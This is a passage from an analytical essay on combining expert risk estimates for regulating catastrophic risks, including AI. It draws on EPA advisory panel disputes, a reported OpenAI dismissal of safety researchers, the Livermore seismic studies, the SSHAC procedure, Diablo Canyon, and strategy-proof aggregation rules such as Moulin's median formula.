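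But the test was likely to exclude some of the best-qualified people. Harvard Law School (2020) summarises court briefs arguing that EPA grants are very competitive and fund work on newly recognised environmental problems, so the winners are often the leading experts on them. Earlier, narrower ethics rules had let grant holders serve as long as they took no part in matters that would specially affect their grants (Midpage, 2020).

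The new bar also exempted state, tribal and local government recipients, Agri-Pulse (2017) reported, and it applied to grants from the EPA but not to funding from the industries the EPA regulates. People with industry ties replaced some of the academics who lost their seats, according to E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels*.

Scientists and nonprofits challenged the bar in several courts. Two courts initially sided with the EPA because they thought they had no power to review the directive, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains. A federal court in New York ruled against the agency in February 2020 and struck down the bar on 15 April, nearly two and a half years after the EPA imposed it. Six days later, a federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could review the directive and that the EPA had not reasonably explained its change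 of policy, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. These rulings faulted the agency's explanation and procedure, but did not establish that Pruitt meant to remove scientists who favoured stricter rules.

A test of this kind can help a developer even if most dissenters pass it or never sit on a panel. Suppose again that one qualified expert in twenty puts a system's risk above the limit. If an entry test disqualifies half of those experts and nobody else, the chance that a random panel of six includes at least one dissenter falls from 26 to 14 per cent. The disqualified experts never submit estimates, so there is no deletion for anyone to dispute.

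### Dismissing or isolating insiders

A developer's employees may learn of a fault before outsiders do. The developer can cut off their access to the evidence without asking a regulator, and can give a reason unrelated to their warnings. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether that reason is genuine.

The US Geological Survey lost a case of this kind after it tried to dismiss a scientist named Emmenegger on performance grounds, citing alleged weaknesses in one of her research papers. The agency had earlier rejected her complaint about scientific integrity. In 2022, after a formal hearing, a judge at the board that hears federal employment disputes ruled that the attempted dismissal was illegal retaliation for whistleblowing, and the full board later agreed on appeal, according to the magazine Engineered Systems.

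The recent dispute at OpenAI remains unresolved. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan reports that it gave no more specifics.

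The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

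Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that involves talking to outsiders. Without knowing what information they shared, nobody outside the dispute can say whether the breach was serious or the punishment fair.

Nobody has shown that the dismissals were an attempt to change a risk estimate, and neither side's reported account mentions one. But dismissals like these could lower an upper bound whatever the employer's motive, because the researchers lose access to evidence and their colleagues may decide to keep quiet. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. A dismissal can also backfire, because former employees no longer have a job to protect and the publicity may lead a regulator to ask for their estimates.

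### When discrediting an expert raises the risk figure

In all these routes, the developer benefits because an estimate is removed. A regulator could instead keep the estimate of an expert whose credibility is in doubt and give it less weight. The method Lohn describes for doing this can raise the upper bound rather than lower it.

Lohn names two figures derived from the shares *C*, *N* and *I* of an expert's opinion. *Belief* in a catastrophe equals *C*, the strength of the evidence for it. *Plausibility* equals *C* + *I*, or everything except *N*, the evidence against it. For a star on the die, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

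If an analyst thinks an expert is only partly reliable, the analyst multiplies *C* and *N* by the expert's reliability and assigns the remainder to ignorance. Lohn's example is an expert who is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and 85 per cent certain there will be none.

| Reliability | *C* (belief) | *N* | *I* | Plausibility, *C* + *I* | Probability, *C*/(*C* + *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
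| 100 per cent | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 30 per cent | 0.045 | 0.255 | 0.7 | 0.745 | 0.15 |

Discrediting the expert weakens the evidence for catastrophe, so belief falls. But it also weakens the evidence against catastrophe, so plausibility rises to almost five times its former value. The probability does not change, because *C* and *N* shrink in proportion. With the die, if the person who reported the two blank faces turns out to be unreliable, those faces become unknown again, and every face could now have a star.

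A regulator that compared the highest plausibility with the tolerance limit would therefore give advocates a reason to discredit reassuring experts. The example panel's most reassuring member put the risk at 0.001 per cent. If this expert claimed no ignorance and an advocate persuaded the regulator that the expert was only 99.8 per cent reliable, the plausibility of catastrophe would rise to about 0.2 per cent, above the limit of 0.1 per cent, and the regulator would reject the system. The developer would have no reason to discredit the seventh expert, because a reliability of 30 per cent would raise that expert's figure from 0.4 to about 70 per cent. But no expert on AI catastrophe is 99.9 per cent reliable, so a regulator that discounted honestly and kept the limit at 0.1 per cent would reject every system.

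Lohn does not propose such a rule, and warns that plausibility is not always an upper bound on probability. Lohn combines the experts' opinions instead of taking the highest figure. Suppose a second expert is 20 per cent certain of catastrophe and 80 per cent certain of none. If both experts are fully reliable, the combined plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule, which sets aside their conflicting evidence and rescales the rest. It is 0.32 under Yager's rule, which treats the conflict as ignorance. If both are only 30 per cent reliable, the figures rise to 0.58 and 0.59.

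Discrediting one expert has a less predictable effect. If only the first expert's reliability falls to 30 per cent, the same arithmetic gives a plausibility of about 0.16 under Dempster's rule, up from 0.042. Under Yager's rule it gives about 0.24, down from 0.32, because a less reliable expert also creates less conflict. An expert with no reliability adds no information, so both rules give the same result as removing that expert. Whether an advocate gains by attacking a reassuring expert therefore depends on how the regulator combines the opinions.

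### Experts who deserve exclusion

A developer can fairly reply that some experts should not be on the panel. Harvard Magazine's *Marc Hauser “Engaged in Research Misconduct”* reports that Harvard found the psychologist responsible for research misconduct. According to Goodman, about 70 per cent of the cases that reached the Office of Research Integrity in the 1990s ended in clearance, so about 30 per cent did not. Even Needleman, after his own ordeal, wrote that science needed better policing.

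Financial ties can also be a good reason to disregard reassuring advice. In the early 1970s the EPA commissioned what it expected to be an independent assessment of airborne lead from the National Research Council. Several panel members and contributors had links to the oil and lead-additive industries, and the agency did not base its health assessment on the report, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. The lead industry cited the report as evidence that leaded petrol was no health concern. A regulator that never discounted anyone's advice would have had to accept that reassurance.

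A fault in an expert's record is a reason to ignore the expert's estimate only if it bears on that estimate. Hauser said that the investigation had concerned only a few papers and some unpublished work, and that independent researchers had replicated many of his laboratory's other findings. A regulator would need 94 per cent confidence before ignoring the seventh expert's estimate, and a formal accusation with a three-in-ten chance of success does not provide that. Even proven misconduct might not provide it if the misconduct occurred in work unrelated to the risk.

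## What happened when one expert raised the earthquake estimates for nuclear sites?

In the 1980s, American nuclear regulators collected expert estimates of earthquake hazard at power plants in the eastern United States, and one expert's estimates were an outlier. Large earthquakes are rare there, so the experts had few past cases and relied partly on judgement. In 1982 the US Geological Survey wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suggest reassessing the hazard. According to the National Research Council, the Survey had reconsidered how likely an earthquake like the 1886 one at Charleston, South Carolina, was to strike there again or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard.

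### Two studies of the same plants

The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a government research laboratory, to estimate the earthquake hazard at 69 plant sites. It also recommended that the industry do its own study, and a group of utilities funded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to study 56 of the sites.

Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how Livermore built its estimates. Eleven seismicity experts divided the region into zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in each zone. Five ground-motion experts supplied models of how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake. Livermore paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert and calculated the annual probability that shaking at each site would exceed a given level. EPRI got its seismicity information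 from six teams of earth scientists instead of eleven individuals.

The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) cites a 1992 analysis that found the medians broadly similar, although Livermore's median is well above EPRI's in two of the three examples the National Research Council gives.

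The averages differed more than the medians because Livermore's estimates covered a wider range, and an average of numbers that span several orders of magnitude depends almost entirely on the largest. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 450, and 90 per cent of it comes from the highest estimate. Without that estimate, the average falls to about 1 in 3,600. The expert with the lowest estimate could switch from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion without visibly changing the result. On the example panel, averaging diluted the seventh expert's estimate enough for the system to pass, but it protects much less against a single high estimate when the estimates are this far apart.

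Experts can also raise the average just by being less certain. If the possible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation σ in natural logarithms, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

The mean is about 1.6 times the median when σ is 1 and more than seven times the median when σ is 2, even though the median is the same in both cases. Livermore's later results had a narrower spread, but for a plant in Arkansas, the mean annual probability of shaking above about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity is still more than four times the median.

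### What Expert 5 changed

One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whom the reports call Expert 5, raised the estimates so much that analysts published results both with and without that expert's models. Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1991) gives both sets of results for a Kentucky uranium enrichment plant near the source of the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811 and 1812.

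The table shows median results for the 500-year level, the shaking that the site has a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding in any year. Peak acceleration is in units of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. The 1-Hz velocity indicates how strongly the ground would shake a structure that sways about once a second.

| Analysis (rock, 500-year level) | Peak acceleration (*g*) | 1-Hz velocity (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
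| EPRI | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| Livermore without Expert 5 | 0.18 | 9.2 |
| Livermore with Expert 5 | 0.23 | 14.0 |
| EPRI and Livermore combined, without Expert 5 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| EPRI and Livermore combined, with Expert 5 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| Final analysis, with long fault ruptures | 0.22 | 15.0 |

Including Expert 5 raised Livermore's estimates of peak acceleration by 28 per cent and 1-Hz velocity by 52 per cent. The effect on the probabilities was larger: it doubled the median annual probability of exceeding a velocity of 14 cm/s, which was the 1,000-year level without Expert 5.

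Expert 5 could raise the median, even though medians are supposed to resist outliers, because each ground-motion expert accounted for many of the pooled results. If the five experts carried equal weight and all of Expert 5's results were higher than everyone else's, adding them would move the median up to the 62.5th percentile of the other four experts' results. Combining Livermore's results with EPRI's in equal shares halved Expert 5's weight, and the effect nearly disappeared.

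The final analysis, in the last row of the table, came out close to Livermore's results with Expert 5 included because it corrected how the earthquake's source was modelled. Both Livermore and EPRI had treated each earthquake as if it came from a single point. A great New Madrid earthquake would break a long stretch of fault, so Risk Engineering judged that neither set of results applied directly to Paducah and made a third analysis that modelled long ruptures. This correction would have been needed whether or not Expert 5 was right about how shaking weakens with distance, so the close match does not vindicate Expert 5. The match is also looser for rarer shaking. At the 5,000-year level, the final analysis gives a velocity of 57 cm/s, against 47 for Livermore with Expert 5.

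Nothing in Risk Engineering's summary or the later reviews suggests that Expert 5 acted strategically. Expert 5 supplied general models of ground motion rather than an estimate for Paducah, which would have made it hard to manipulate the verdict on one plant. But someone who wanted to alarm regulators could have used such models to raise the estimates for every site at once, and the results would have looked the same.

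### Asking the experts again

In 1987 Livermore traced its disagreement with EPRI to three technical choices. The two studies counted earthquakes down to different minimum sizes and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore corrected for local site conditions. But these differences did not explain why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

Livermore found a better explanation when it looked at how it had questioned its experts. In the 1980s it had sent the seismicity experts questionnaires based on a standard formula for earthquake frequency,

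log *N* = *a* − *bm*,

where *N* is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude *m*. The experts had to give values for *a* and *b* in each zone, and then state how uncertain they were about them.

This way of asking could produce rates that no expert believed. Suppose an expert's best values are *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, which imply one earthquake of at least magnitude 4 every year and one of at least magnitude 7 every 1,000 years. The expert also thinks that *a* could be as high as 4.4 and *b* as low as 0.9. Together, these imply an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 about every 80 years. But they also imply about six of at least magnitude 4 every year, which the expert would know from the historical record is wrong. If *b* is 0.9, *a* has to fall to 3.6 to keep the rate of earthquakes of at least magnitude 4 at one a year, and those values imply one of at least magnitude 7 only every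 500 years.

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned the experts again. This time it interviewed the seismicity experts individually and showed them how their earlier answers compared with recorded earthquakes. The interviewers asked how many earthquakes the experts expected at two particular magnitudes, and how uncertain they were about each number, instead of asking for *a* and *b*. The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research before their interviews, then estimated the shaking from earthquakes of given sizes at given distances.

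The seismicity experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank greatly. According to Sobel, the mean annual probability of shaking above 0.2 *g* fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new seismicity answers alone reduced it about fivefold. The reduction from the new ground-motion answers ranged from nothing at some sites to a factor of ten at others.

According to the National Research Council, Livermore concluded that the two studies differed because it and EPRI had questioned their experts differently. Once Livermore allowed for this, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. Livermore also revised its computer code, and the experts had newer research to draw on, so the re-elicitation doesn't isolate the effect of the questioning. But the experts' preferred values changed little, which supports Livermore's conclusion.

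Livermore's figures were higher than EPRI's mainly because the questions put to the experts were faulty, though a suspicious reader could have blamed alarmist experts for the high figures or the utilities' money for the low ones. A regulator who removed the experts with the highest estimates would have lowered the overall figures without discovering the fault.

### The SSHAC procedure

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. The committee published its procedure, also known as SSHAC, in 1997. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, describes the current version, which has four levels, from a small study at Level 1 to a large and expensive one at Level 4. Recent studies of American nuclear plants have mostly used Level 3.

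The procedure separates people who argue for a view from people who decide how much weight it deserves. At Level 3, a team of evaluators first holds a workshop to identify the important questions and the available data. At a second workshop, *proponents* argue for their own models, and the evaluators and other experts challenge them. The evaluators then become *integrators*. They build a set of alternative models, give each a weight, and take responsibility for the result as a fair picture of what the evidence allows. At a third workshop, the team learns which of its choices affect the hazard most, so that it can reconsider them before the final calculation. At Level 4, a separate facilitator guides several evaluators and combines their judgements.

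A panel of independent reviewers follows the study from the start and must confirm at the end that the team considered the relevant evidence without bias. The team must also document its work in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation.

The integrators' task is to represent "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range covers its upper and lower limits. The integrators therefore include an outlier if they find it technically defensible, however far it lies from the other views, but they may give it little weight. In NRC practice the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a view with very little weight may lie outside it.

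This gives an outlying expert much less power than a worst-case rule does. Suppose integrators treated the average of the six original estimates on the example panel as one view and the seventh expert's 0.4 per cent as another. They would have to give the seventh expert about 19 per cent of the weight to push the weighted average over the 0.1 per cent limit. An advocate would have to persuade them that the high estimate was plausible, not just submit it. The developer could not remove it merely by pointing out that it was extreme. But both the advocate and the developer would have a strong interest in who the integrators were.

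The National Research Council reviewed the original procedure and praised its clear separation of roles. But it doubted that experts could judge the views of a whole scientific community, and it thought some of the recommended statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the full range of defensible views. Confidence in the result has to come from how the team worked and from the reviewers' approval.

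There is some evidence that the procedure makes studies more consistent. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty hazard assessments, about half of which followed SSHAC. The amount of uncertainty varied more among the studies that did not follow it, though the choice of SSHAC level made little difference. Consistent studies can still all be wrong, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn that analysts may copy the uncertainty they see in earlier work.

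### Peter Bird and Diablo Canyon

The procedure had a harder test at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. From 2011 to 2015, the plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), carried out a Level 3 study of earthquake sources around the plant. Peter Bird, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented his models at the second workshop in 2012, including estimates of how fast the region's crust is being compressed.

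Twelve years later, Bird argued that PG&E had badly underestimated the danger. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group seeking the plant's closure, had retained him as its expert. In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024), he told the state's utilities commission that PG&E had nearly excluded shallow thrust faults beneath the plant, on which compression pushes one block of crust up over another. An attached declaration says PG&E's models appear to be "custom-built to minimize seismic hazard". His 2012 presentation is modest evidence that he held his views on compression before he became an advocate.

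Bird based his estimate on the January 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, in which the fault slipped by an average of 2 metres. He calculated that thrust faults under the Irish Hills, next to the plant, slip by up to 2.8 millimetres a year in total. At that rate they would accumulate 2 metres of slip in about 715 years. If such an earthquake would damage a reactor core, the annual probability of core damage is about 0.14 per cent. PG&E's estimate was 0.003 per cent, about 47 times lower.

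Bird's figure implies a 2.8 per cent chance of core damage over twenty years, while PG&E's implies about 0.06 per cent. If a regulator had used a worst-case rule with a limit of 0.1 per cent for that period, the verdict would have depended on whether it admitted Bird's estimate.

The SSHAC team had used Bird's idea that thrust faults could be lifting the Irish Hills, but not the high slip rate that made his estimate so alarming. According to NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025), the team included elements of his thinking in one of three alternative models of the local faults. It also allowed for earthquakes on unknown faults, including thrust faults that slope at 35 degrees. But it gave the two main faults beside the hills slip rates of only 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres a year.

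According to the NRC, PG&E bases its case on old marine terraces, whose heights show the hills rising as a rigid block at 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres a year. The company used satellite positioning data only as a secondary check, because there were few stations nearby and none offshore. PG&E (2025) describes a further assessment, required by state law, that the company carried out in 2023 and 2024 along the lines of a Level 1 study. The NRC says that in this assessment, PG&E's slip rates for the main faults generally agreed with newer models based on satellite data, including one that Bird helped develop.

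Bird cites the same model as evidence for about 2 millimetres of compression a year across the hills. Both readings could be correct if much of the movement occurs on faults that nobody has mapped, as Bird believes. In San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace's *Comments on Proposed Director’s Decision Regarding Seismic Core Damage Frequency* (2025), he applied the procedure's own test to PG&E's fault models and called them "not technically defensible". He argued that folded rock layers show the hills are not rigid, and that friction makes new thrust faults form at about 25 degrees, whereas PG&E had modelled faults with slopes of up to 80 degrees. Much of this criticism used maps and data that PG&E had published, so Bird did not have the problem of an outsider who cannot see the developer's evidence.

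The NRC sided with PG&E in June 2025 and refused to order the plant to close. It thought surveys were highly unlikely to have missed the 70- to 100-kilometre offshore fault that Bird had inferred. Bird had said in response to a draft of the decision that his total did not depend on that one fault, because several smaller ones could produce the same movement. The NRC answered that PG&E's models already included a combined rupture of two known faults, and that recorded earthquakes under the hills showed a mixture of sideways and thrust movement, not the pure thrusting Bird described. Its detailed answers to his comments did not address the argument about friction.

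The decision also relied on the SSHAC reviewers' approval of PG&E's study. Bird had already complained that the state's safety committee for the plant was relying on the company's peer review instead of judging his estimates on their merits. His complaint points to a weakness in the procedure, because if a later regulator treats the reviewers' approval as proof that the weights are right, a dissenter whose view received little weight has to overturn the whole study to have that view reconsidered.

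The safety committee has since appointed three consultants of its own to examine the concerns raised by Bird and others. Their work was still under way in October 2025, according to an agenda posted by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (2025). A separate state panel, IPRP (2026), wanted PG&E to use a higher slip rate for the offshore Hosgri fault and to give much less weight to data the panel considered poor. PG&E had told the safety committee that shaking rose by only 3 per cent in an analysis that included the higher rate.

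None of this has closed the plant. The NRC's commissioners rejected an appeal in July 2025, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *DIABLO ZOMBIES?!*. The agency renewed the plant's licences in April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), a letter urging California's legislators to keep both reactors running until the mid-2040s. State law still requires the reactors to close by 2030. The governor chose not to push for a longer extension in 2026, Hanna (2026) reports in *Senator Laird ‘not totally surprised’ by Diablo Canyon extension delay*.

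## Which ways of combining estimates remove the reward for exaggeration?

At Diablo Canyon, a team of evaluators decided how much weight to give Peter Bird's ideas, and Bird later contested the result. A fixed formula for combining estimates would leave less room for such disputes. But experts who know the formula can adjust their estimates to suit it, so the decision-maker needs one that doesn't reward them for doing so.

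Whether a rule for combining estimates can remove the reward for exaggeration depends on what the experts want. Suppose each expert has a *single-peaked preference*, meaning they want the group's number to equal their own estimate and like it less the further it moves away in either direction. Someone who believes the risk is 0.02 per cent would rather see the group settle on 0.03 than on 0.05. This could describe a scientist who wants the official figure to be right, but not a participant who cares only about the verdict. Under this assumption, a rule is *strategy-proof* if no expert can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others submit.

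*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) explains why some assumption about how experts rank the possible results is unavoidable. If experts might rank them in any order, then by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a rule that can produce three or more results is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one expert always gets their way.

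### Why averages reward exaggeration

The mean of the six estimates on the example panel is about 0.028 per cent. The expert who believes the risk is 0.08 per cent can raise the mean to exactly that by reporting 0.394 per cent. An expert who believes *r*, on a panel of *n* whose other members' estimates add up to *S*, can bring the mean to *r* by reporting *nr* − *S*, as long as that is a valid probability. Hitting *r* exactly requires knowing what the others will report, but anyone who expects the mean to be too low can gain by overstating a little.

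The other five experts can exaggerate too. They all want a number below 0.08, so each does best to report zero. The sixth expert can respond by reporting 0.48, which brings the mean back to 0.08. Nobody can then improve their result, because the five cannot go below zero and the sixth already has the desired number. This is the only stable outcome, and it gives the same number the worst-case rule would have produced from honest estimates. When all the estimates are close to zero, experts have far more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards.

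The geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product of *n* estimates, has the same fault. It gives about 0.013 per cent for the example panel. If the expert who believes the risk is 0.08 per cent claims instead that catastrophe is certain, the mean rises only to 0.041 per cent. That is still below 0.08, so the expert gets the closest result by submitting the highest estimate allowed.

### Why the k-th highest estimate does not

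The decision-maker could instead rank the estimates from highest to lowest and use the *k*-th one as the group's number. With *k* = 1 this is the worst-case rule, and with *k* = 4 on a panel of seven it is the median. Every rule of this type is strategy-proof.

Call the group's number *g*, and take an expert who believes *r*.

- If *r* is below *g*, the expert wants *g* to fall. But at least *k* other experts have submitted *g* or more, and their estimates stay where they are. A false report can only leave *g* unchanged or raise it.
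- If *r* is above *g*, the expert wants *g* to rise. But at most *k* − 1 estimates are above *g*, and this expert's is already one of them. A false report can only leave *g* unchanged or lower it.
- If *r* equals *g*, the expert already has the ideal result.

The expert who believed 0.08 gained by submitting 0.394 under the mean because the size of every estimate affected the group's number. Under a *k*-th highest rule, an expert whose estimate is above the group's number has no more influence by submitting 50 per cent than by submitting 0.08.

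When the panel has an even number of members, the ordinary median can still reward exaggeration because it is usually calculated by averaging the two middle estimates. On the example panel these are 0.01 and 0.02, so the median is 0.015. The expert who believes 0.02 could raise the median to 0.02 by reporting 0.03. The decision-maker can prevent this by always using the higher of the two middle estimates, or always the lower. The higher one is more cautious and makes the example panel's median 0.02.

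### Moulin's theorem

Economist Hervé Moulin worked out what all the strategy-proof rules look like. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask each person only for their favourite number and treat everybody alike. Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it can take the form

*g* = median(*r*₁, …, *rₙ*, *α*₀, …, *αₙ*),

where *r*₁ to *rₙ* are the experts' estimates and *α*₀ to *αₙ* are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, in ascending order. The fixed numbers have the name *phantom voters*, because they enter the calculation like extra estimates that nobody submitted. The decision-maker must choose them before seeing the real ones. With *n* estimates and *n* + 1 phantoms there is always an odd number of values, so the median is the (*n* + 1)th from the bottom.

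Jennings and colleagues explain where the phantoms come from. Under a strategy-proof rule, replacing an estimate below the group's number with 0 leaves the group's number unchanged. The number can't fall, because then an expert who believed the original estimate could gain by reporting 0. It can't rise either, because then an expert who believed 0 could gain by reporting the original estimate. Similarly, replacing an estimate above the group's number with 1 makes no difference. The rule's behaviour therefore follows from what it does when every expert reports either 0 or 1. The phantom *αⱼ* is the number the rule gives when *j* experts call catastrophe certain and the rest call it impossible.

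Under the *k*-th highest rule, that number is 0 when fewer than *k* experts call catastrophe certain, and 1 otherwise. The rule therefore has *k* phantoms at 0 and the rest at 1. On the example panel, the worst-case rule has one phantom at 0 and six at 1. In ascending order, the thirteen values are one 0, the six estimates and six 1s, so the seventh is the highest estimate, 0.08 per cent. With three phantoms at 0, the seventh is the third-highest estimate, 0.02 per cent.

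The theorem also allows some useless rules, under which nobody has a reason to lie because nobody's estimate affects the result. If all the phantoms are at 1, the group's number is always 1 and the decision-maker rejects every system. If they are all at 0, every system passes.

Phantoms between 0 and 1 allow more subtle rules. Suppose *α*₀ is 0, *α*₁ equals the tolerance limit of 0.1 per cent, and the rest are 1. If every estimate is within the limit, the group's number is the highest estimate. If one expert goes over the limit, the group's number is 0.1 per cent and the system still passes. If two do, the group's number is the lower of their two estimates and the system fails.

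By Moulin's formula, this rule always gives the same verdict as the second-highest rule. The median exceeds the tolerance limit only if at least *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 values exceed it, so the system fails when the number of estimates above the limit is at least the number of phantoms at or below it. Every strategy-proof rule that treats the experts alike therefore gives the same verdict as a vote on whether the risk exceeds the limit, with a fixed number of votes needed for rejection. Apart from the rules that ignore the experts altogether, only that number affects how the rules' verdicts differ, and it is the *k* of the *k*-th highest rule.

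Groups of experts can't gain by lying under these rules either. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of voting theory, Moulin showed that when preferences are single-peaked, groups can't manipulate any rule that individuals can't manipulate. For example, experts who all want a lower worst-case figure can't bring it down together, because the expert who set it isn't one of them.

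### When the definition of catastrophe is still open

Moulin's theorem covers a single number, but a decision-maker may care about several levels of harm, or may not yet have decided which level counts as a catastrophe. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends the theory to experts who submit probabilities for a whole scale of outcomes, such as the size of a volcanic eruption.

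A rule for combining estimates is *level-strategyproof* if experts can't gain by lying at any threshold on the scale, such as a thousand deaths or a million. If the group gives a higher probability of staying below a threshold than an expert believes, no false report by that expert can lower the group's probability, and if the group gives a lower one, no false report can raise it. The experts therefore have no reason to lie even if nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter, so a regulator could collect the estimates before defining catastrophe.

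When experts forecast ordinary events, an organiser can pay them according to what happens. Laraki and Varloot rule out such payment for events that are far in the future or where a bad decision could be catastrophic, such as volcanic eruptions and irreversible global warming. They therefore look for a combining rule that encourages honesty. They also have a practical reason to expect experts to advise strategically. The US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, and some of those committees have caused controversy over conflicts of interest.

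Applying the median separately to each outcome would not work. Suppose three experts divide 100 per cent between no serious harm, a serious accident and a catastrophe:

| | No serious harm | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert B | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert C | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Median of each column | 98 | 2 | 2 |

The medians add up to 102 per cent. Laraki and Varloot avoid this by combining cumulative probabilities, the chances that the outcome will be no worse than a given level. For "no serious harm" the median is 98. For "no worse than a serious accident" the experts give 100, 98 and 98, so the median is again 98. The group's figures are therefore 98 per cent for no serious harm, 0 per cent for a serious accident and 2 per cent for catastrophe. These add up to 100 per cent, but they rule out a serious accident, which two of the three experts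 thought possible.

No rule can avoid this kind of compromise completely. Laraki and Varloot cite an established result that if the group's probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that same event, the rule has to be a weighted average. A weighted average rewards exaggeration unless one expert has all the weight. They also prove that, on a continuous scale, every level-strategyproof rule that respects unanimous agreement will sometimes exclude an outcome that at least one expert considers possible.

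Laraki and Varloot then show that the level-strategyproof rules that treat the experts alike are those that apply Moulin's median formula at each threshold, with phantoms that may change between thresholds. Two further conditions narrow the choice. If all the experts rule out an outcome, the group must rule it out too, and if they all give some probability to a range of outcomes, so must the group. Only the rules that take the *k*-th ranked probability, with the same *k* at every threshold, satisfy both conditions.

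The worst-case rule, which Laraki and Varloot call "the most cautious response", is one of these. For each threshold, it uses the estimate of the expert who is most worried about that threshold being crossed. If one expert is the most worried about small accidents and another about extinction, the group's figures will be more pessimistic overall than either expert's own.

Laraki and Varloot dislike that these rules let one expert's opinion settle the result at each threshold. Their alternative spaces the phantoms evenly, at 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on. Like an average, it gives each outcome an equal share when every expert is certain of a different one, but it is also strategy-proof. For rare catastrophes, however, it works no differently from the worst-case rule. On a panel of six, the lowest phantom above zero is at 16.7 per cent, far above every estimate on the example panel, so the rule returns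 the highest estimate. With a tolerance limit of 0.1 per cent, the two rules would always give the same verdict unless the panel had at least 1,000 members.

### Strategy-proof, but decided by one expert

The worst-case rule passes all these tests of honesty, but a single newcomer can still decide the verdict. Strategy-proofness means that experts on a given panel cannot gain by misreporting. It doesn't limit how far one estimate can move the result, and it doesn't cover changes to the panel. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent an advocate from swaying the verdict by recruiting a sincere expert with an extreme view.

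Suppose a seventh expert joins the example panel and submits either 5 per cent or zero. The trimmed mean in the table is the average of the estimates left after the decision-maker discards the highest and lowest.

| Rule | Original six (per cent) | With a seventh at 5 | With a seventh at 0 | Strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (worst-case rule) | 0.08 | 5 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Second highest | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Yes |
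| Median | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.028 | 0.74 | 0.024 | No |
| Trimmed mean | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.017 | No |
| Geometric mean | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0 | No |

When the seventh expert submits 5 per cent, the system fails under the worst-case rule and the mean but passes under the other four rules. Two of those four, the trimmed mean and the geometric mean, still reward exaggeration. Only the median and the second-highest rule are both strategy-proof and robust to one extreme estimate.

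The geometric mean protects only against high outliers. Because the estimates are multiplied together, a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other experts say. Banning zeros would not solve the problem. If six experts each put the risk at 1 per cent, a seventh could bring the geometric mean down to the tolerance limit of 0.1 per cent by submitting one in a billion. Under this rule, a developer would gain more by recruiting one very confident optimist than by discrediting any one of the six.

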